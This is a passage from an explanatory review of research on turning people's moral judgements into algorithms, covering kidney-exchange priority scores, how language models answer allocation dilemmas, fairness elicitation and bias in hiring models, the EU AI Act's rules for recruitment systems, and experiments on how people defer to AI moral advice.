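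If this correction is right, three weights closely reproduce the eight separate scores. Age has the largest weight, followed by drinking and then past cancer. This is some evidence that a weighted sum can summarise a crowd's choices between patients described by only three attributes. But the survey could not have revealed thresholds, because each attribute had only two values.

### Using the scores to break ties

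Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B. Two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both, because its donor can give only one kidney. Either swap allows two transplants, and a standard program picks one arbitrarily.

Freedman and colleagues' program breaks such ties by picking the solution whose recipients have the highest total score. It would never give up two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. The researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such trades, because participants had only compared one patient with another.

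Each of the 20 simulations covered five years, with patients and donors joining and leaving the exchange every day. Each planned transplant had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many real matches fail at the last minute. With or without the scores, about 62% of patients found a match. All eight types of patient did about equally well without the scores, but when the scores were used, patients of the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least popular type.

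Nearly all of this effect was among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor. These pairs are hard to match because type O patients can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs were matched at similar rates whatever their scores.

The same judgement about drinking could therefore keep one patient from getting a transplant and barely affect another, depending on blood types that the participants never considered. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts against using such priorities. An exchange that adopted them would at least need to tell hard-to-match patients that they bear most of the risk.

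The order of the scores mattered much more than their exact values. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. The size of the gaps can affect a choice between groups, though such cases evidently had little effect on the overall results. For example, with the original scores, saving the top and bottom patients in the table gives a higher total (1.003) than saving the second and third (0.339), but with evenly spaced scores it gives a slightly lower one (1.993 against 1.997).

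This is reassuring, because the gaps between scores have no clear moral meaning. The top patient's score is over four times the next one's because participants rarely chose against the top patient, which does not mean they thought saving that patient was four times as important.

For a real exchange, Freedman and colleagues recommend using more than two values for attributes such as age, and involving patients, donors and hospital staff. They would also let the people making the judgements consult experts, for instance about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They doubt that medical training helps much in deciding how much a patient's children should count.

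### Giving minority views some influence

When two patients compete for one place, this program always favours the young, healthy, light drinker, although some participants disagreed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) reused the survey answers to build a program that sometimes chooses the patient a minority preferred.

Freedman estimated a bell-shaped distribution of weights, which describes the average weight on each attribute, how much people differ, and which weights tend to occur together. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor.

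In an invented example, the average weight on being 30 rather than 70 is 2.4, with a standard deviation of 2. About 12% of draws would be negative, and for those donors the program would favour the older of two otherwise identical patients.

Freedman compared the programs by each recipient's rank, from 1 (best) to 8, according to the weights drawn for their donor. Across 50 simulations of each program, the median average rank was 3.24 for the new program, 3.66 for the one with fixed scores, and 4.06 for one that ignored patients' attributes. All three matched about 62% of patients.

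The improvement over fixed scores is less than half a place. The test also favours the new program, because it measures success against the same random weights that the program uses to choose. Nobody asked the survey participants which results they preferred.

With fixed scores, patients of the most popular type almost always found a match. With random weights, each type's chances were between those under fixed scores and those under equal treatment, so patients of unpopular types did somewhat better than with fixed scores.

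This resembles picking one person at random and following that person's weights, which Feffer and colleagues considered as a way to give minorities proportional influence. Both methods have the drawback that a patient could miss a transplant because of an unlucky draw. But a program that breaks ties arbitrarily also leaves patients to chance, without reflecting anyone's views.

### Letting models vote on food deliveries

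Freedman and colleagues surveyed people online who had no particular connection to a kidney exchange. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead asked people with a stake in the decisions. The researchers worked on an algorithm for a service that transports donated food on demand and must balance fairness against efficiency. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page describes the work as a partnership with an international food rescue organisation.

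In the *WeBuildAI* framework, each stakeholder builds a model of their views, and the model's rankings count as that person's votes. Suppose a bakery has 40 spare loaves. A food bank two miles away has already received three deliveries this month, and a shelter ten miles away has received none. The vote would decide which one gets the bread, with the food bank ranked first by the models of people who care most about short journeys and the shelter by those of people who care most about sharing food evenly.

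Noothigattu, one of Lee's co-authors, had also worked on the voting system for self-driving cars. That system averaged everyone's weights in advance to save time. A food service has more time and fewer people to consult, so it can keep each person's model separate until the vote. The result may then depend on the voting rule. In Nowak's AllotNet, designed for humanitarian aid, one person sets the final weights instead.

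*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness, which concerns how decisions are made rather than who benefits. People can feel confident in a model that predicts their choices badly. But for writing a policy, a model that someone has examined and endorsed may represent them better than one that copies all their inconsistencies.

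### Giving language models the same choices

A hospital might hope to replace surveys with a language model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested this by giving choices from three human studies to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

One set contained 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

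The models' answers also varied much less than the human group's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, whereas no model departed from its own usual answers more than 6.2% of the time. These figures compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many people, and individuals are also fairly consistent when asked the same question again. But the difference matters for a hospital that would use one model for every patient, because the model's consistent answers would hide how much people disagree.

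The researchers also used Freedman and colleagues' eight patients. Every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two patients. Among the other four, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two Gemini models reproduced the human order. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient when ages differed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker when drinking differed. These four models behaved as if they followed a rule of thumb that starts with one feature, rather than adding up all three.

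Even these priorities depended on how the researchers presented the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the most weight to a patient's drinking history when they could see their earlier answers, but to age when they received each question separately. A hospital using these models could unknowingly let the format of its questions decide which factor matters more.

When the choices included flipping a coin, people used that option across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" made little difference overall.

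The researchers then tried *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They used 30 answers from each of 132 people, or 3,960 in all, and tested the models on ten more answers from each person. The table shows held-out accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
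| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning improved every language model, but the best one only matched a decision tree trained on nothing but the same answers. For patients described by three features, the language models were therefore harder to interpret than the tree without being clearly more accurate.

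After fine-tuning, the models also began to flip coins, but over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A hospital that sent every predicted coin flip to a committee would therefore send it many of the wrong cases.

### Patients who contributed to their illness

A model trained on people's judgements may favour light drinkers because those people blame heavy drinkers for their illness, or because they expect heavy drinkers to benefit less from a transplant. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) separated these explanations in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* by describing two patients who were alike except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. Patient B had since stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and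 live equally long. The options were to choose Patient A, Patient B or decide randomly.

The researchers tested 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those people had given in an earlier study. On the scales below, 1 means strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Decided randomly | 29% | 83% |
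| Unfair to decide by Patient B's habit | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Patient B was responsible for the habit | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Patient B's own fault not to get the kidney | 4.8 | 2.9 |

About 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. Most models nearly always decided randomly, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

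Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, because the models rated patients as responsible but this did not affect who they chose to receive the kidney. People and models agreed most closely about responsibility in a separate set of scenarios, where they rated responsibility for the habit at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5 respectively. In the scenarios that included a choice, the models also assigned less responsibility than people did, so people and models differed partly in the judgement itself.

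Much of that difference depends on what Patient B could have known. The models' average rating of responsibility for the kidney failure was 5.1 when Patient B had known the risk, but 2.1 when neither Patient B nor most of the community knew and the information was hard to find. People's ratings barely differed between these two cases. The models treated a patient who had received false reassurance, whether from a person or an AI system, much like one who could not have known.

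Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models apply a stable principle of equal treatment. In a follow-up test of five models, 97% of the written reasoning in the relevant cases acknowledged Patient B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This evidence is limited because a program classified the reasoning by keywords, and the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its choice.

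When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. Some of the apparent commitment to equal treatment therefore came from seeing many similar cases in a row.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Wording does not explain the difference. When the newer study replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin", five of its models chose that option 74% of the time, down from 79%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models choose readily between patients who differ in age, health or dependents, but not between patients who differ only in blame.

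That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some pairs in the earlier study differed only in drinking, and the models still usually chose the lighter drinker. They may have treated drinking as a factor in recovery, which the newer scenarios ruled out. The two studies also shared only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so part of the difference may come from the change of models. Running the earlier questions on the newer models, with and without a statement that both patients would recover equally well, would help separate these explanations.

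### Rules that aim at survival

A hospital can also write a readable rule without collecting any moral judgements. Suppose it has one ventilator and two patients. Patient A has a 70% chance of surviving with the ventilator and 50% without it. Patient B has a 50% chance with it and 10% without it. The ventilator would add 20 percentage points to A's chance and 40 to B's, so a hospital whose rule is to save the most lives would give it to B.

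The hospital could learn such a rule from past patients' records, perhaps as a short decision tree, and later check its predictions against which patients survived. Smoking would count only if it changed how much a patient would benefit, and having dependents would not count. The rule could predict survival accurately and still conflict with most people's judgements.

The hospital cannot learn from survival records that saving the most lives is the right aim. It could also try to save the most years of life, or give the ventilator to whoever was most likely to survive with it, which would mean choosing A. Someone has to choose the aim before the calculation begins. Freedman and colleagues made a similar choice when they put the number of transplants ahead of the survey scores.

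## Hiring and other selections of people

An employer with hundreds of applications and ten interview slots could train a model to rank applicants, but would first have to decide what the model should learn from. The model could learn from recruiters' past decisions, which are usually the easiest data to find, or from people's judgements about which applicants it would be fair to treat alike. A model trained on past decisions reproduces whatever recruiters did, including things they should not have done.

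### Copying past decisions

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once used a computer program to screen applicants before interview. The AI Incident Database reproduces Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 editorial about the case, *A blot on the profession*. A member of staff developed the program to save work and, it was hoped, make screening more consistent. According to the Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, the program learned from a sample of earlier screening decisions.

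In December 1986, two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. According to the Eticas Foundation, up to 60 applicants lost interviews for these reasons. The commission investigated. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *St Georges Medical School*, the school accepted the allegations as proven and changed its procedures.

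Testing the program's held-out accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because rejecting a woman whom the staff had also rejected would have counted as a correct prediction. Greater consistency could even have made things worse, because an applicant could no longer hope that a less prejudiced member of staff would read her form.

An employer could instead train a model on how well people performed after being hired. But the employer has performance records only for the people it hired, and if those records are managers' ratings, they may contain the same prejudices.

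### Fairness as a limit on the model

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use people's judgements to restrict a model that learns from other data. They think that people often cannot define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. Participants therefore see pairs of people and choose one of four answers:

- the two should be treated alike
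- the first should be treated at least as well as the second
- the second should be treated at least as well as the first
- the two may be treated differently, without any constraint

Participants compare how two people should be treated, without saying whether either should get the job. The model decides that by predicting an outcome in the data as accurately as it can within the limits that participants have set:

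minimise error(D)

subject to:

P(i) − P(j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ, with αᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair

(sum of wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ over all pairs) / |A| ≤ η

D is a set of decision rules, each used with some probability. P(i) is the resulting chance that person i gets the favourable decision, and wᵢⱼ is the share of participants who said that j should be treated at least as well as i. The designer tolerates a gap of up to γ between the chances of any two people, and αᵢⱼ is the part of the gap between i and j that exceeds γ. |A| is the number of pairs that participants judged, counting each direction separately, and η is the limit on the average excess.

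In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal apply for a job. Ana and Ben have the same qualifications and experience, but Ana took two years off to care for a parent. The employer's records label Ben and Cal as suitable and Ana as unsuitable. A panel judges all three pairs of applicants and decides that only Ana and Ben should be treated alike.

Without that judgement, the model can match the records by giving Ben and Cal a 100% chance of an interview and Ana none. If γ is 0.2 and η is 0, Ben's chance can be at most 20 percentage points higher than Ana's. The average error is then at least (1 − 0.2) / 3, or about 27%. Raising η to 0.05 allows an excess of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 if the whole panel marked the pair, and 0.6 if only half did:

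| Limits | Largest gap between Ben and Ana | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 points | 0% |
| γ = 0.2, η = 0 | 20 points | 27% |
| γ = 0.2, η = 0.05, whole panel marked the pair | 50 points | 17% |
| γ = 0.2, η = 0.05, half the panel marked the pair | 80 points | 7% |

"Error" here means disagreement with the employer's records. If recruiters labelled Ana unsuitable only because of her career break, correcting that judgement makes the model fairer but raises its error. An employer who chose the limits with the lowest error would therefore keep the recruiters' prejudice.

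The limits also don't determine how high the candidates' chances are overall. With a gap of 20 points, the model could give Ben a 100% chance and Ana 80%, or Ben 20% and Ana none. Both solutions have the same error and satisfy the panel equally well, but Ana would strongly prefer the first.

### The experiment with criminal records

Jung and colleagues tested their method on criminal-justice data rather than hiring data. They used records of 5,829 Florida defendants that ProPublica had collected for its analysis of COMPAS. The model had to predict which defendants would be arrested again within two years. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, described by sex, age, race and criminal history, and said whether the two should be treated equally. They said yes for 1,432 pairs, about two thirds of the total.

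The researchers then fitted a separate model for each student. Without fairness limits, the model was wrong about 32% of the time. For some students, fairness could improve a lot with little extra error, while for others the error rose towards 50% as the limits tightened. The error was generally higher for students who marked more pairs (a correlation of about 0.69). But even among those who marked about 16 pairs each, it varied by nearly eight percentage points, so which pairs they chose also mattered.

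When the researchers combined everyone's judgements, roughly a quarter of the marked pairs accounted for all the conflict with accuracy. An employer with a similar result could ask the panel to discuss those pairs, though the optimisation would simply override some of them.

The results show that the method can turn judgements into a working model, and that people's ideas of fairness differ a lot, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting decisions are fair. The students had no stake in the outcome, and Jung and colleagues measured error on the same records they used to fit the models. They warn against using the results to change COMPAS. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) recommends that larger studies of this kind tell participants more about the people being judged and how the algorithm works, and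 take account of participants' own stakes, experience and politics.

The fitted model is also harder to interpret than a single weighted sum. The algorithm builds it over many rounds (1,000 in one example), adding one decision rule in each, and then picks among these rules at random. A rejected applicant could learn which rule the program picked, but that would not explain why another rule might have accepted her.

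### Which definition of fairness people choose

Researchers have also proposed mathematical definitions of fairness that apply to whole groups. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and six of the men and three of the women are qualified. A model that selects exactly the nine qualified applicants makes no mistakes, so it satisfies *error parity*, which requires the same share of wrong predictions in each group. But it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so it violates *demographic parity*, which requires the same share of favourable predictions in each group.

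Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which definition best matched ordinary people's judgements. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk saw the predictions of two algorithms for ten imaginary people, along with the true outcomes, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. Each participant answered up to 20 such questions, which a program chose by active learning. One hundred people judged predictions of future crime and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. The table shows the percentage whose answers clearly matched each definition:

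| Definition: what must be equal across groups | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people predicted positive | 80% | 73% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Share of truly positive people predicted negative | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to care about equal rates of particular errors in crime predictions and equal accuracy in cancer predictions. Instead, most chose demographic parity, which does not depend on whether the predictions are correct.

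That doesn't mean most people would want demographic parity in hiring. It is the easiest of the four definitions to check by eye, so some participants may have chosen it to save effort. The researchers tested this explanation by calculating the other measures for 20 more people in each scenario. Seventeen people's choices still matched demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only nine people's did in the cancer scenario. The word "discriminatory" may also have drawn attention to differences between groups. One participant wondered afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

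Participants also never had to give up accuracy for parity, because the two algorithms in each question were equally accurate overall. In a separate survey, the researchers had people choose between algorithms with higher overall accuracy and algorithms whose accuracy was more equal for men and women. People put more weight on overall accuracy when mistakes could lead to death or jail than when the stakes were lower. Srivastava and colleagues also cite a study of loans by Saxena and colleagues (2018), in which people preferred each applicant's chance of approval to be proportional to the applicant's chance of being the best choice. An employer would therefore need to survey people about hiring itself, with realistic differences in applicants' qualifications.

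Such a survey could also ask which attributes may count at all, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney allocation. Srivastava and colleagues cite similar research on crime prediction, in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) studied why people consider it unfair to use certain features. But even using only attributes that everyone accepts would not be enough to prevent discrimination.

### Permitted attributes that stand in for forbidden ones

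If an employer uses a readable weighted sum, a rejected applicant can find out that her career break lowered her score by a point, and argue that it should not have. An auditor can check that the model gives no weight to sex or ethnic origin, though a permitted attribute can have much the same effect.

Suppose that 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have had a career break, and that a break lowers an applicant's score by 1. The model applies this penalty to everyone and does not include sex, but the penalty lowers women's average score by 0.4 and men's by 0.1. An auditor could not work this out from the weights without also knowing how common career breaks are in each group.

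Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on interviews with people familiar with the project. The tool had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but Dastin reports that the tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

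Removing the obvious terms was therefore not enough, and even someone who could see every word's weight might not have suspected "executed". According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination. Dastin also reports that the tool's results were almost random, which was probably another reason.

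Names can also stand in for ethnic origin. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After taking qualifications and some other factors into account, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of getting a place, by a factor of 1.46. Having a European surname predicted the schools' decisions better than ethnic origin did, which the study treats as a sign of direct discrimination. A model trained on these decisions could learn to discriminate by surname, even if the schools had deleted every record of ethnic origin.

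Deleting those records would also make the discrimination harder to find. To detect a stand-in, an auditor usually has to compare results across groups, which requires knowing each person's group. The auditor must then judge whether the attribute is relevant enough to the job to justify the difference. Fairness elicitation could help with that judgement. A panel that repeatedly marks pairs like Ana and Ben is objecting to the penalty for career breaks, even if no one has identified career breaks as a stand-in for sex.

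### What the law allows

Anti-discrimination law takes priority over popular opinion. Even if 90% of survey participants thought an employer should prefer men for a job, an employer that acted on that view would break the law in places that forbid sex discrimination.

The EU AI Act adds duties for the systems themselves. Its *Annex III* classifies as high-risk the systems that employers use to filter applications or evaluate candidates, and those that decide admission to schools and universities. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, this includes tools that rank candidates for recruiters who can overrule the ranking, if the ranking is a main input to their decisions. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a human does not by itself change the classification, so an employer could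 not avoid the duties simply by calling its model an adviser.

The Commission exempts a system from the high-risk classification if it looks for bias in anonymised records of completed hiring decisions without influencing current ones. An employer could therefore fit a readable model to its recruiters' past choices to check whether they had penalised career breaks, provided it did not then use the model to rank new applicants.

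The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and admissions systems. These duties include detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to look for bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This could help auditors find variables that act as proxies for ethnic origin.

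Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the December 2027 date will be subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older ranking tool without meeting the new duties, but anti-discrimination law would still apply to its decisions.

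## Whether a learned judgement is a reason to act

The law limits how an employer may use a model's ranking, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has a good reason to follow the ranking. The same question arises when a surgeon is about to give a kidney to one patient, but a model trained on hundreds of her earlier choices predicts that she would choose a different patient if she were rested and informed. It isn't obvious that she should change her mind.

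### The case for listening to the model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the fullest case that the prediction should carry some weight. They begin by noting that people make bad moral judgements when they don't know the relevant facts, forget some of them, get confused by too many at once, are angry or afraid, or favour their friends. Nearly everyone accepts that these are faults, since people cite them when they criticise each other's judgements. A surgeon who learns that she judged without knowing the relevant facts therefore has a reason, by her own standards, to reconsider.

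Asking a committee doesn't remove the problem. Members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to go through all the information, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and can slip into groupthink.

The idea of correcting people's judgements comes from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. He argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew too little about capital punishment to judge it, and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they say confirmed this. They conclude that researchers can estimate how people would judge under better conditions, as well as how they judge now.

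For kidney allocation, their procedure has six steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and administrators which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney.
2. Edit the answers to remove vagueness and repetition, and add features that philosophers have proposed.
3. Show the edited list to new participants, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed.
4. Ask people to choose between patients when the relevant features conflict.
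5. Fit a model to each person's choices.
6. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The first five steps resemble other kidney surveys. The sixth could make the model's judgements wiser than those of the person it copies. In an invented example, a surgeon's choices imply weights of 0.9 for each decade of life gained, 0.6 for each dependent and −0.2 for each daily drink. Patient A would gain two decades, has no dependents and had four drinks a day. Patient B would gain one decade, has one dependent and didn't drink. A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5, so the model predicts that the surgeon will choose B 62% of the time. If an experiment shows that doctors stop counting past drinking once they learn that it doesn't affect recovery, the drinking weight can be set to zero. A then scores 1.8 and B still scores 1.5, so the model predicts that she would choose A 57% of the time.

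The correction in this example comes from other doctors. This surgeon may have already known the facts about recovery and counted drinking because she holds patients responsible for it. In that case, the corrected model no longer represents her view. Researchers would need to test how information affects each person whose model they correct, or at least people who count drinking for the same reason.

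The value of a warning also depends on how often the surgeon and the model make mistakes. Suppose that, when tired, she departs from her considered view in 15% of cases, and that the model mispredicts that view in 10%, independently of her. The two will disagree in 22% of cases, and she will have departed from her considered view in about 61% of those. When they agree, the chance that she has departed from it falls from 15% to about 2%.

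These invented figures support Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's recommendation that the surgeon be more confident when the model agrees with her and take a second look when it disagrees. They don't support letting the model overrule her, because almost four in ten warnings would be false alarms. Real agreement would probably be less reassuring, because close calls are hard for both the surgeon and the model, so both would more often be wrong on the same cases.

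### Who decides what counts as bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call a judgement biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it. They use surveys to identify those features. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority of participants did not want the choice to depend on a patient's race, religion, gender, wealth, politics, sexual orientation or dependence on government aid. Participants disagreed about whether mental health, criminal records and dependents should matter.

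Participants therefore decide a great deal, but researchers word the questions, edit the list and set the majority required. Disputed features are the hardest to handle. If 55% of people think a criminal record should not count, it is unclear whether the other 45% are biased or simply disagree. Treating their view as a bias would let a narrow majority change the minority's models.

One could avoid this by correcting each person only by their own standards, which fits Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's stated aim of not imposing standards that people reject. A surgeon who tends to favour parents would then get a warning if they say that dependents are irrelevant, but not if they think dependents matter. This works for a personal adviser, but a hospital that wants one rule for all its patients still needs a single list.

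Confusion is harder to identify than bias. Suppose a participant gives great weight to dependents when the survey describes each patient by nine features, but not when it describes them by three. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would take this as some evidence that the extra features caused confusion, but they admit that dependents may matter to this person only in certain contexts. In their example, having many children may stop counting in a patient's favour if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Somebody has to decide which set of answers reflects the participant's considered judgement, and they can't do so from the answers alone.

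### What people think of AI advice

Even good advice helps only if people take it into account, and accepting it uncritically is dangerous. Researchers have mostly studied how people respond to advice from language models, which give it in prose, rather than from interpretable models of a person's own judgements. The results need careful interpretation because people can prefer advice or follow it without doing the other, and can do both when the advice is wrong.

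Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. They took 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. In September and October 2023, they showed the dilemmas and answers to 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. They did not tell anyone who had written which answer.

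Some participants rated single answers for usefulness, and their ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's answers did not differ significantly. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. Overall, they chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for the online participants, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the MBA students. Of the three groups, only the online participants differed significantly from an even split, and only 11 experts made these choices.

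Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 642 people recruited online, who each saw five of the dilemmas:

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

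They conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. But the question changed between the first and second rows, as they acknowledge, so some of that rise may come from the wording. The comparison between the second and third rows is cleaner: naming the source lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

According to Terwiesch in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. An average answer is close to what many readers already think, so they may well find it sensible. A columnist who tells readers something they hadn't considered could get lower ratings while giving better advice. The ratings therefore can't show whether a model reasons well or expresses common opinion fluently. GPT-4 is several generations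 old, and newer models may write more appealing advice, but the ratings still wouldn't test whether that advice is correct.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) raised the same doubt earlier. A representative sample of American adults compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, at first without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Meincke and colleagues report that participants rated GPT-4's reasoning above that of undergraduate philosophy students, including for intelligence and trustworthiness. The Psychologist's account of the study suggests that models trained mainly on Western texts may produce generally accepted positions, which people find more persuasive.

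Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, looked more closely at the effect of the source. Qian works at Google DeepMind, but they tested two old models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Thirty people and the two models judged 60 scenarios and gave reasons. Another 153 people read these answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model's set of answers and 71% for the other's.

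In scenarios where the reader would have to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge, participants agreed more with the AI answers than with the human ones, though the difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. But they generally agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not it had written them.

Garcia and colleagues didn't assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so those beliefs may not have caused the disagreement. Disliking an answer may have led a participant to decide that a machine wrote it. In another set of answers, edited to look more human, words such as "sacrificing" were associated with both suspicion that AI wrote the answer and disagreement with it. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the label matters, because they chose at random who would see it.

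### What advice does to people's judgements

People may follow advice from a source they distrust. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 British participants six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote advice for each side. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

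On a 100-point scale, participants who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read the generous advice. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect this difference, although participants rated the human adviser as more reliable.

In a second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions and got either helpful or ridiculous replies, such as a suggestion to try daily interpretive dance in response to a question about lazy teammates. Participants given ridiculous replies rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma shifted their judgements about as much as the helpful version's advice did.

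The third experiment tested whether reasons matter. The chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards selfishness, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice once they have checked that it seems good enough.

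That conclusion may be a little too strong. A main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, which anyone could see from the dilemma. Participants who received no reasons may have thought of this one themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they deferred without thinking. But *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, also found that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

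These findings suggest that explanations alone are unlikely to curb undue deference. People noticed when a reason was absurd, but plausible reasons did not make them more selective. Such reasons may even encourage misplaced trust, since Landes and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot most trustworthy when it gave sensible reasons.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect them much from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. Similarly, *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that learning an AI had written advice on personal and social problems lowered people's opinion of the author's competence but not their intention to follow the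 advice.

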